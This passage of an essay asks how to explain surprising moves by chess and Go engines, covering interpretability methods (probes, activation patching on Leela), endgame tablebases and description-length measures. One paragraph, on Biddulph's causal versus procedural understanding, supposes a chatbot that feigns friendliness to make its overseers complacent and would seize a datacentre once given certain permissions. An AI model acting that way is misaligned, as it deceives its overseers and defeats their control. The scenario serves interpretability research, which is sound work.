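Even the weaker standard is hard for a language model to meet. Hebbar and colleagues give an example of a comment that praises a queen move to e4 for centralising the queen, attacking a bishop on b4 and preparing to enter Black's position along the e-file. The queen is in the centre, but it doesn't attack b4, and a pawn on e5 blocks the file. In another of their examples, a language model judge gave a comment 4.9 out of 5 although two of the comment's three main claims were false.

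They tested six models on 325 position-move pairs. Without tools, the share of false claims ranged from 10.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 55.5% for the small model Qwen3-8B. Access to an engine and to programs that check the board more than halved GPT-5.4's share, to 9.2%, and helped it recognise bad moves, which it could hardly do unaided. But checking facts doesn't show a model which facts matter. With tools, GPT-5.4 still mentioned only about 44% of the experts' ideas, and no model mentioned more than 61%.

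Explaining a move by its outcome depends on keeping track of the pieces through a line of play, which is particularly difficult for language models. *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (2026) reports that training a model on commentary greatly reduced its misreadings of the board, but that it still had difficulty tracking the pieces over longer sequences of moves.

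None of this measures whether an explanation matches what the engine computed. The models in the test without tools received a position and a move, with no record of how any engine had chosen it. Even if every claim in a comment had been true, the comment would have described the board, not how an engine chose the move.

### Matching the steps

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its steps also match the network's. More exactly, suppose an explanation implies a state sᵢ at each layer i, where the network's actual activations are xᵢ. The explanation is explanatorily faithful over a set of inputs to the extent that sᵢ is close to xᵢ at every layer.

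An explanation can be true of a move without matching how the program chose it. Suppose three programs play noughts and crosses and choose the same move on every board. The first checks whether a move would let the opponent safely make a double threat, the second searches every continuation to the end of the game, and the third looks up each position in a table its programmer filled in beforehand. "It avoided a double threat" is true of the move whichever program played it, but it matches only the first program's steps. A complete list of continuations matches the second program's steps, and neither explanation matches how the third chose the move.

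To apply the definition to a chess network, a researcher has to specify which activations represent "double threat", since a phrase can't be compared with a list of numbers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for when activations represent a property. First, the activations must carry information about the property. Second, the network must use that information, so that removing it makes the network perform worse. Third, a researcher must be able to make the network misrepresent the property by inserting those activations when the property is absent.

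Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that networks contain explanations because they generalise. A network that does well on positions that were not in its training data must have learned regularities in that data. Regularities allow a short description to replace a long list of observations, as an equation and a starting point can replace a record of everywhere a pendulum has been. Ayonrinde and Jaburi infer that structure of this kind forms inside the network during training. On their view, the steps by which the network turns an input into an output are the reason for that output, and researchers can try to extract those steps instead of inventing an explanation that fits.

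The argument gives researchers something to look for, but doesn't guarantee they will find a chess idea. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that a network may have memorised some answers or may rely on a collection of faulty heuristics. They also accept that how precise an explanation should be depends on what it is for, so their view is compatible with the purpose-based account.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the study of the network alone, and warn that this may not explain a larger system built around it. Move 37 is a clear example because it apparently came from AlphaGo's search rather than its policy network. A perfect account of the policy network would explain why AlphaGo nearly didn't consider the move, but not why it played it.

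### Knowing how and knowing why

Biddulph (2025), in *Procedural vs. Causal Understanding*, distinguishes knowing how to carry out a strategy from knowing why it works. He knows that ibuprofen relieves pain but not how, so he has procedural understanding without causal understanding. He has causal but not procedural understanding of tightrope-walking, because he knows that the walker has to keep his centre of gravity above the rope but couldn't do it himself.

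He thinks causal explanations matter more for AI. For example, "Answer questions in a friendly and helpful way" may be a good procedural explanation of what a chatbot does. But suppose the chatbot is friendly because this makes its overseers complacent, which will let it seize control of a datacentre. People would very much want to know that. But nobody can directly check a claim about why a system follows its strategy. A procedural explanation is easier to check, by seeing whether it helps a person or another AI solve new problems.

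Biddulph hopes to get the causal explanation by this easier route. If a procedural explanation has to work in every situation, it will eventually have to include the cause. The chatbot's full procedure would also include attempting a takeover if the overseers ever grant it certain permissions. Similarly, a chess novice can memorise the opening moves of the Sicilian Defence, but needs to know why they work once an opponent does something unexpected.

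This is convincing about why a strategy works, but less so about why a system follows it. A rule for noughts and crosses that gives the right move on every board will probably mention double threats or something equivalent, because an explanation without them would be a long list. But the three programs above behave identically on every board, so no procedure can reveal which of them is playing. The chatbot is an easier case because its motive affects its behaviour in some situations, but testers who never granted the permissions would still find that "be friendly and helpful" worked perfectly.

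Biddulph would judge a procedural explanation by whether it helps people solve problems, but this test can favor an unfaithful explanation. If an engine has a bad habit, an explanation that omits the habit will help people more than a faithful one. The engine's mistakes are often the best evidence of how it chooses moves, so a test of faithfulness would also have to reward an explanation for predicting them.

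Micah Carroll objected in a comment that causal understanding can do harm because a limited mind may be unable to use a detailed causal model. Biddulph replied that this is true in ordinary situations, but the detail becomes useful as the demands rise. In chess, a player can't use a network's millions of parameters, but a developer looking for a bug may need a few of them.

Biddulph also worries that an AI may learn heuristics that "just work", without containing any understanding of why they do. The heuristic would still be a faithful explanation of such a system's choice, but it wouldn't tell a player why the move was good. An explanation that did would have to come from outside the system. Whether engines contain such an understanding is partly an empirical question, and researchers have begun to look inside them.

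### Concepts that a network encodes

The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from a network's activations whether a concept is present on the board. McGrath and co-authors used probes in their 2022 study of AlphaZero to track when during training, and in which layers, human chess concepts became detectable. A successful probe is evidence that the activations contain information about the concept, which is Harding's first criterion, but not that the network uses that information, which is the second.

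In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) tried to test more directly whether a program uses a concept. They studied an AlphaZero program for Hex, in which one player tries to connect the top of the board to the bottom and the other the left side to the right. A basic concept in Hex is the bridge, a pair of stones with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player can fill the other, so the stones are effectively connected. The researchers trained probes for nine such concepts. They also built boards on which the program would win if it made the right reply and lose if it didn't. By the end of training, the probes could detect the concepts and the program could use the helpful ones, such as the bridge, to win.

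Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no counterfactual study, so they didn't show that when the network fails to recognise a bridge on a board, it also fails to use it there. They add that a program could pass all the tests for helpful concepts with just one cruder idea, that of interrupting a chain that is about to win.

They found that during training, the search discovered the moves a concept calls for before the network encoded the concept. An observer at that stage could truthfully have said that the program's moves completed its bridges. But the program was getting those moves by searching continuations, so a faithful explanation would have been a set of lines of play.

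*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes work from 2023 in which Li and co-authors ran the missing kind of experiment on another game, Othello. They trained a network to predict legal moves from the moves so far, and a probe could read the board from the network's activations. When they altered those activations to represent a different board, the predicted moves shifted towards ones that would be legal on that board.

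A recent chess study shows why it matters whether a network uses the information it contains. The network Maia-2 predicts the move a human player of a given rating would make. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected over a million positions in which it predicts a blunder at the lowest rating and the best move at higher ones. They trained probes for 172 concepts, such as threats to particular pieces. The probes were about 96% accurate on average, and their accuracy hardly varied with the rating.

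Maia-2 encodes the threat about equally well whether or not it goes on to blunder. "It recognised the threat" is true in both cases, so by Lipton's condition it can't explain why Maia-2 played the good move rather than the blunder.

When Jiao and colleagues strengthened internal features linked to the relevant concept, Maia-2's accuracy at the lowest ratings rose from 14.4% to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% under random steering. This suggests that the weight given to encoded concepts varies with the rating. Retraining the network's last layer raised accuracy further, to 82.8%, but this is weaker evidence about the original cause because retraining taught the layer the right moves. Jiao and colleagues say this result shows what can be recovered from the network, not where the original difference arises.

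### Lines inside a network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found evidence that a network that doesn't search can still represent lines of play, not only concepts or habits. They studied Leela Chess Zero's policy network with the search switched off, using 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker version doesn't. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4.

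Leela's network keeps a separate set of activations for each square, which allows an experiment called activation patching.

1. The researchers change one detail of the board, such as a single piece, so that the winning move no longer works. They choose a change that has little effect on the weaker network, which makes it likelier that the difference lies in a later move.
2. They run the network on both boards and save its activations.
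3. They run it on the original board again, but overwrite the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered board.
4. They measure how far the log-odds of the right move fall. For a move with probability p, these are ln(p / (1 − p)).

In the example, the rook's later destination, h4, is one of the squares that matter most, although White's first move goes to g6. Over all the puzzles, patching the destination of White's second move in layer 10 lowered the log-odds by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a move's probability from 50% to 13%. Excluding that square, the altered square and the first move's destination, patching the most important remaining square in each puzzle lowered the log-odds by only 0.55 on average.

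Jenner and colleagues also found a connection that carries information from the later move's destination to the first move's. Setting this single connection to zero lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could predict White's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained network.

This supports the outcome-based account, because an expected continuation can exist inside a network and affect its choice even when no search has produced it. The proof that nobody can recover a program's intentions from its values doesn't rule this out, since activations contain much more than a value. But the puzzles all have a single winning line, and the researchers picked them because they seemed to require looking ahead. The researchers make no claim about quiet positions, where the network might rely on something closer to a concept.

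Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the work to longer lines and found traces of moves up to the seventh, counting both sides' moves. The strength of the effect varied greatly with the type of position. He also looked at 609 puzzles with two promising lines. When he altered the squares that mattered to one line, the network often switched to the other, which comes close to a faithful explanation of why it chose one move rather than another.

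### A mate found and then dropped

An expected line of play can influence a network without deciding its move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the network's final move-choosing step to its earlier layers to see what Leela would play if it stopped there. In thousands of puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles, an earlier layer ranked the right move first but the final output favored another. Many of these puzzles end in checkmate, and 87.3% involve a sacrifice. In about two-thirds of cases, Leela's policy network replaces the winning move with a quiet one.

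Sandmann and colleagues repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on 8,648 forgotten puzzles and found that look-ahead worked much as it does in solved ones, though with somewhat smaller effects. This is evidence against the obvious explanation that the network failed to look far enough ahead. The network also did not generally rate the quiet move as more likely to win. In 97.0% of the puzzles, its second output, which estimates who will win, rated the position after the winning move higher than the position after the move that the policy network preferred.

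This is awkward for a Davidson-style explanation by the program's own estimates, which here favoured the move that the network rejected.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected a general preference for safety, which they saw growing in the late layers. They tested this by shifting the activations in layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This restored the winning move in 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 that it had failed before and failed 129 that it had solved. Random shifts helped much less. With the layer 13 shift, the network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the shift seems to make the network more aggressive in general, as well as undoing the override. They call the preference a primary cause, but admit that they can't say how the network implements it.

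*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines another version of Leela's network in a position where White can checkmate at once by taking on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. Lin and colleagues traced the checkmating move's lower percentage to overweighted features concerned with defending White's pawn on g2. This is a single case, but it supports the same conclusion.

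A preference for safe moves looks like one of Biddulph's heuristics that just work. It is sensible in most games but wrong in some puzzles, and nothing in these studies suggests that the network checks whether it applies. The puzzles show the network making mistakes, while the dispute is about surprising moves that are good, but the same preference presumably operates when the quiet move is best. A commentator might then explain the move by a deep plan, and that plan might be why the move works, even though the network would have chosen any safe move that looked similar.

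Given enough time, the full engine uses search to find the winning move in forgotten puzzles. It needs more search than it would if the network's last layer hadn't lowered that move's probability. "Leela prefers safety" may therefore explain the network's choice of move, but only why the full engine takes longer to find the winning one.

### Which intervention would settle it

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sorts evidence about networks into associations, interventions and counterfactuals. Probes provide evidence of association. To show that a named concept caused a choice, a researcher has to change the concept inside the network while keeping the board position the same, and see whether the choice changes.

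Suppose that v is a concept vector and z the network's activations in the position to be explained. Let c be the typical value of the score v · z on boards where the concept is absent. Replacing z by

z′ = z − (v · z − c) v / ‖v‖²

gives the position the score c and changes nothing at right angles to v. If the concept caused the choice, the surprising move should now lose ground to its foil. With invented numbers, the surprising move might fall from 60% to 20% while the expected one rises from 20% to 50%. The reverse change, on a look-alike board that lacks the concept, should make the network play the move where it doesn't work. Schut and colleagues' amplification of known themes was a step in this direction.

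Almost any large disturbance can change a network's move, so a changed move alone doesn't show that an explanation matches the computation. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of chess reasoning in a language model, warns that an effect which appears under only one kind of intervention may be a side effect of that intervention. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) used good controls in an experiment on 100 pairs of nearly identical boards with different best moves. When a language model's late activations from one board were copied to the second, the model chose the first board's best move in 66 pairs, compared with 10 when nothing was copied and 12 when the activations came from an unrelated board. Copying at earlier layers had no effect. A test of a concept would add a comparison with other concept vectors, since "king safety" explains little if removing "open file" has the same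 effect.

Testing an expected line requires a different change. In an engine that searches, one can lower the evaluation at the end of the line and run the search again. If the engine sacrificed its queen on b7 because of the mate on e8, then treating that mate as an ordinary check should stop it from making the sacrifice. The engine with the bug would take the pawn anyway, because it never considered the recapture. The intervention therefore distinguishes two engines that play the same move, which inspecting the board could not do. Cruz's method provides a similar test for a network without search.

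There is less evidence of this kind for Go. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) connected a language model to KataGo's internal activations and trained it to predict amateurs' moves. The model predicted mid-ranked players' moves correctly 48% of the time, compared with 36% for a model of the same size that received KataGo's top moves as text. KataGo's activations evidently contain more information than its list of top moves, but the experiment doesn't show what KataGo itself does with that extra information.

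To test whether a single line explains move 37, researchers would lower AlphaGo's evaluation of one continuation after P10 and repeat the search. If AlphaGo still chose P10 whichever continuation they lowered, no single line was the reason, and the move's high average came from many different continuations. They could then test a concept, such as Regan's influence towards the centre, by removing it from the value network's activations in every position the search reaches. If P10 then fell behind P7, but stayed ahead after random changes of the same size, influence would be part of why AlphaGo played the move. Somebody without access to AlphaGo could reasonably run the experiment on KataGo instead, but the result would explain KataGo's choice rather than AlphaGo's.

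## Moves for which no short concept may exist

People can name the concept behind a surprising move only if one exists that is short enough to state. If some good moves have no such concept, the view that an adequate explanation must name one has a problem. Move 37 may be an example, according to someone who has studied how strong Go programs play for years.

### Move 37 again

When Biddulph asked for an explanation of move 37, David Wu, the main developer of KataGo, replied in 2025 that the move was less remarkable than its reputation. A recent KataGo network, trained on self-play, treats it as an ordinary candidate, giving it a probability of about 25% before any search. AlphaGo's policy network, trained on human games, apparently gave it 0.01%. Modern engines' evaluations hardly change at move 37 or over the next two or three moves. Lee's reply was fine, and both players had other options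 about as good. So the move was not uniquely best, and it did not decide the game, although Hassabis believes it did.

AlphaGo may have chosen P10 arbitrarily over moves about as good, with no concept behind the choice. But the commentators were surprised because they thought P10 was bad, so we still need an explanation of why it isn't.

Wu doubts that anyone can usefully explain the move in words. He considers the plausible continuations fairly simple, with no critical tactics, but it is hard to judge whether the resulting shapes will be worth having over the next 50 to 100 moves, given the rest of the board. He expects that neither people nor programs could work that out by search alone. Professionals in 2016 lacked the intuition that such an exchange could be good in such a position, and a verbal explanation would probably satisfy people's curiosity without telling them anything real.

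If Wu is right, move 37 is also hard to explain by showing the outcome, because the lines of play end in positions that take the same difficult judgement to evaluate.

Biddulph is more hopeful and expects understanding to grow fairly smoothly with effort, even in very difficult subjects. He points out that a 30-minute video can give a viewer a rough idea of a quantum algorithm. To him, most strategies discovered by AI seem comprehensible once somebody explains them properly. For example, one strategy that can be described in a sentence came from OpenAI Five, a 2018 program for the video game Dota 2, which gave a lot of early gold to supporting characters, who don't usually have priority for it. However, people are more likely to report a strategy if they can describe it, so the known examples probably make machines look easier to explain than they are. Biddulph is also unsure whether a superintelligent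 system's strategies have good explanations even in principle.

### Perfect moves, worked out backwards

Nobody knows the true value of the position before move 37, which makes this disagreement hard to settle in Go. In chess, computers have worked out the perfect move for every position with few enough pieces. The results are called endgame tablebases. Stiller (1996), in *Multilinear Algebra and Chess Endgames*, credits the mathematician Richard Bellman with the method, which works backwards from checkmate. To find White's wins:

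1. List every arrangement of the chosen pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move.
2. Mark the positions in which Black is in checkmate.
3. Mark every position in which White can move to a marked one.
4. Mark every position in which Black has a legal move and all of Black's legal moves lead to marked ones.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there is nothing new to mark.

White can force a win from the marked positions and no others. The number of rounds before a position is marked shows how far away the win is. Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, so the program looks those up in smaller tables. This is the minimax rule again, but it starts from finished games and needs no estimates.

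Stiller's program analysed endings with six pieces, each with up to 7.7 billion positions. In one, White has a king on f7, a rook on g7 and a knight on g8, while Black has a king on b1 and knights on c2 and c6. White wins by starting with the king to e6, but against the best defence it takes 243 moves just to capture a knight safely. A later table put checkmate at move 262. (In an ordinary game, Black could claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move.)

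Stiller prints all 243 moves and calls the analysis of such positions "fairly impenetrable". The chess writer Tim Krabbé thought a grandmaster understands the moves no better than someone who learned chess the day before. The table proves that the king move wins, but unlike the proof of the three-move smothered mate, this one is far too long for anyone to follow.

Some results from the same tables are easy to explain. Stiller gives a position in which White has a king on a1, a bishop on a2 and knights on f8 and h7, and Black has a king on c2 and a rook on h8. White wins if Black is to move, but only draws if White is to move. The rook is stuck in the corner because the bishop guards its only exit and the knights guard each other. The kings race towards the rook, and White's king captures it if it arrives first. With White to move, Black's king keeps White's king in the a1 corner. A knight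 move would lose a knight, and a bishop move either gains nothing or gives Black time to win the race. Chess players call this a mutual zugzwang, a position in which whoever has to move is worse off.

### Looking for rules in the tables

Michie (1985), an AI researcher, describes one of these tables, which Ken Thompson computed for the ending of queen against rook. Thompson's program used it to defend, always choosing the move that delayed defeat longest. At a conference, he invited two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, to win with the queen. Every position they faced was a win for them, but they failed even after many attempts. The program's defence struck them as bizarre. For example, players of this ending learn never to separate the king from the rook, and the program evidently broke this rule. The masters had a short rule for how the defender should play, but it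 wasn't accurate enough to prepare them for perfect defence.

In the 1980s Michie, Ivan Bratko, Danny Kopec and the endgame expert John Roycroft looked for rules that players could learn from such tables. In the famous case of two bishops against a knight, Bernhard Horwitz and Josef Kling had claimed in 1851 that the side with the knight could hold a draw, but two independent computer analyses showed them wrong. Citing work by Michie and Bratko, Stiller reports that people found the winning method quite difficult to understand. Experts could not reliably judge some six-piece endings either. In 1972, Roycroft called rook and bishop against two knights a known draw. Stiller's program found that White wins from 96% of the positions with White to move, though this figure includes positions where White can capture immediately.

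Researchers called problems of this sort "ultra-complex domains", meaning that no effective human concepts exist for them and experts can't construct any. The evidence from these endings supports only the weaker claim that experts had not found such concepts.

A program did find a short rule in another case. Michie (1982) compared three ways of performing a difficult classification of chess positions:

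| Method | Time (milliseconds) | Memory (thousands of words) | Time × memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax search | 7.67 | 2.1 | 16.1 |
| Looking up the answer | 1.12 | 67.7 | 75.8 |
| Decision tree | 0.96 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

A decision tree applies a series of tests to a position to reach an answer. A machine built this one, which uses about a twenty-seventh of the lookup table's memory and runs eight times as fast as the search. A compact rule can therefore replace both a list of answers and a search through outcomes, but players could use the tree only if they understood its tests.

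Another approach is to give up perfect play. Sadikov and Bratko (2006), in *Learning Long-Term Chess Strategies from Databases*, automatically divided chess endings into stages with different objectives and had a program learn a separate way to evaluate positions in each stage. They wanted strategies that reach their goals reliably, as a human expert does, but not necessarily as quickly as possible. This should make the play easier to explain, since a slower plan can avoid fast moves that work only because of chance details of the position.

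A slower plan doesn't help when only one move wins. *Just one of 17,823,400,766 positions*, an article on the chess news site ChessBase, shows a position where all but one of White's moves let Black draw. ChessBase doubted that readers could understand the ending, but said a few decades of intense work might be enough.

### How short is short enough?

One can make "compact" precise by counting bits. Suppose an examiner has N positions and wants to record which of them call for a certain move. If a fraction p of them do, an efficient code needs about

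N × H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

With 100 such positions among 1,000, p is 0.1 and H(p) is 0.469, so the list takes about 469 bits. A rule's description length is the number of bits needed to state the rule and then list its errors, and the rule is worth having if this length is less than 469 bits.

A rule of ten terms from a vocabulary of 64 takes 60 bits to state, at 6 bits per term. If it makes 20 errors, listing them takes 1,000 × H(0.02), or about 141 bits. The total is 201 bits, less than half of what is needed without a rule. If it makes 90 errors, listing them takes about 437 bits and the total is 497, which is more than having no rule. A rule with 90 errors is right 91% of the time, only one percentage point more often than "never play this move", which takes almost no bits to state. The 60-bit rule stops saving bits at about 82 errors.

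Most sets of positions have no rule this good. There are more than 2⁴⁶⁰ ways to pick 100 positions out of 1,000, but only 2⁶⁰ rules of 60 bits. Even if each rule is allowed 20 errors, these rules cover fewer than one in 2²⁶⁰ of the possible sets. But the positions where a given chess move is right aren't a random set, because the rules of chess determine them.

A concept has to be quick to apply as well as short, which is why Michie's comparison of both time and memory is useful. The rules of chess and the five steps above are a short description of a whole tablebase. By description length alone, they make White's king move at the start of the 243-move win easy to explain, but nobody could carry out those steps at the board.

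A long rule can also save more bits than it takes to state if it applies to enough positions. A rule with 20 errors per 1,000 positions saves about 328 bits per 1,000, before counting the bits needed to state the rule. Over a billion positions it saves 328 million bits, so even a rule that took 100 million bits to state would leave a net saving of 228 million. At 6 bits per term, that rule would have about 17 million terms. A neural network might contain a rule of this size. The complete seven-piece tablebase is a less useful example for players. It stores 424 trillion positions in 18.4 terabytes, or about a third of a bit each, which is very good compression but contains nothing a person could learn.

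Wu's view of move 37 is consistent with this. KataGo's network can pick out the move without searching, so unless its training included that game, it has probably learned a regularity that covers many positions. That regularity may be too long to put into words.

### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that looks for ways to verify what neural networks will do, has proposed a related measure. In ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, Jacob Hilton (2024) proposed adding two quantities, both in bits:

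total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The surprise of an explanation is the number of things in it that work out for no apparent reason. The other term is how unlikely the result still is, given the explanation.

Hilton's example is a random-looking circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs that outputs TRUE for all 256 possible input combinations. Without any explanation, this is as surprising as 256 coin flips that all come up heads, which is 256 bits of surprise. A partial explanation is that the last gate is an OR, which gives TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs. Stating this takes 1 bit and reduces the surprise to 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106.25 bits, for a total of about 107.25 bits.

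Next, the NOT gates in the top half match those in the bottom half. Noting this adds 15 bits to the explanation but makes the outputs only slightly less surprising, so the total barely falls, to 107.17 bits. The AND and OR gates also match up, and noting that adds 7 more bits. With this last pattern, one can see that the bottom half is exactly the negation of the top half. One of them must therefore be TRUE, so no surprise remains and the total drops to 23 bits.

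A pattern can therefore seem almost worthless until somebody notices another that goes with it. Half of a concept could seem just as worthless to a chess student who learns it and plays no better.

Surprise accounting also differs from description length in that it gives credit for a reason in the structure of the circuit, which brings it closer to what a player wants to know. The shortest description of the circuit's outputs is "always TRUE", which doesn't explain why they are always TRUE. Similarly, a 60-bit rule may specify where a move works without giving the reason.

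ARC accepts a lookup table as a good enough explanation if a network has memorised some facts and no other explanation has a lower total. Someone who holds the outcome-based account could say the same about the long tablebase wins. But it is hard to know when to stop looking for a shorter explanation. Hilton knew that his circuit had no further structure because he had built half of it with random choices and copied the rest, but nobody has such a record of how a good move in Go came about.

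Putting a number on an explanation takes some judgement too. In the discussion of *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, ARC conceded that much of its accounting was still "somewhat ambiguous or informal". Its researchers have since considered other standards. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's later work, they conjecture that a method that exploits the underlying structure can estimate anything at least as well as random sampling can. For a surprising move, the test would be whether one can predict the result from an understanding of the position at least as well as by playing out many games. An explanation could pass this test even if it were too long to state.

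### A missing word, a skill or only the outcome

A defender of the concept-based account can reply that a concept may be short in a vocabulary that people haven't learned yet. Suppose a new term takes 600 bits to define and allows a 12-bit rule that gets all but 20 of the 1,000 positions right. Stating the rule and its errors takes 153 bits, compared with 469 for the list. For these positions alone, the definition takes more bits than it saves. But if the term yields an equally good rule for a second kind of move, the total is 600 + 2 × 153 = 906 bits, less than the 938 needed for two lists. "Zugzwang" must have been worth defining for a similar reason, and Stiller's explanation of the trapped rook is shorter because the term exists.

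A defender can give this reply about any move, because the right word may always be one that nobody has found yet. To be testable, the reply needs a maximum length for the word's definition and a minimum number of kinds of move that the word must cover.

A different reply is that people can learn a concept by practice without being able to state it. Wu thinks that if today's professionals have a better intuition for moves like move 37, it comes mostly from practice and feedback with modern programs, not from reasons they could put into words. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's positions also improved without a description of any concept. Such knowledge can still count as a concept by Schut and colleagues' definition, though it would fail the last part of Biddulph's test. This reply implies that an adequate explanation may consist of examples and feedback. Berliner and Day's failure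 is only weak evidence against it, because people have little time to practise at a conference.

The outcome may also be all that an explanation can show. This seems more plausible for the 243-move win than for move 37, since KataGo's network favours move 37 before the program searches any continuations. It could also be true of only part of a long win. Black's knights may dodge for a hundred moves without any pattern, and then the last 20 moves may follow a plan that any strong player would recognise.

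### Evidence that would tell them apart

Endgame tablebases are the best place to look because the right answers are known. Researchers could take all the positions of one ending in which a single quiet move wins, train decision trees and neural networks of increasing size on half of them, and count the errors on the other half. If a small tree did well, there would be a short rule. If only a large network did well, the ending would have a regularity too long to state in the tree's terms. If nothing much smaller than the table did well, that would favour the view that an explanation can only show the outcome.

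Where only a large network succeeded, the researchers could add some of its internal features to the vocabulary and look for short rules again. A few features that gave good rules in several endings would be strong candidates for new concepts. A feature that worked in only one ending might just encode part of the lookup table.

A test for unstated skill would have players practise the ending for several months, with each mistake corrected from the table. They would then face new positions, including look-alikes, and write down the rules they thought they were using. A second group would study only those rules. If the first group did well and the second did not, the players who had practised would have learned something they couldn't state. If both groups did well, the concept could be put into words, but nobody had yet done so. Running the written rules as programs, as Press and Golubev do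 with motifs, would help check whether the second group failed only because the rules took too long to apply.

One good rule is enough to show that a short concept exists, but a failed search cannot show that none does, because there are about 10¹⁸ rules of 60 bits even in a fixed vocabulary, and people can always add to the vocabulary. For Go, the same experiments would have to use KataGo's judgements in place of a table, and KataGo can be wrong. One part of Biddulph's test would still be worth giving to professionals who have trained with modern engines. They could look at boards similar to the one before move 37 and pick those that call for a fifth-line shoulder hit, without having to say why.
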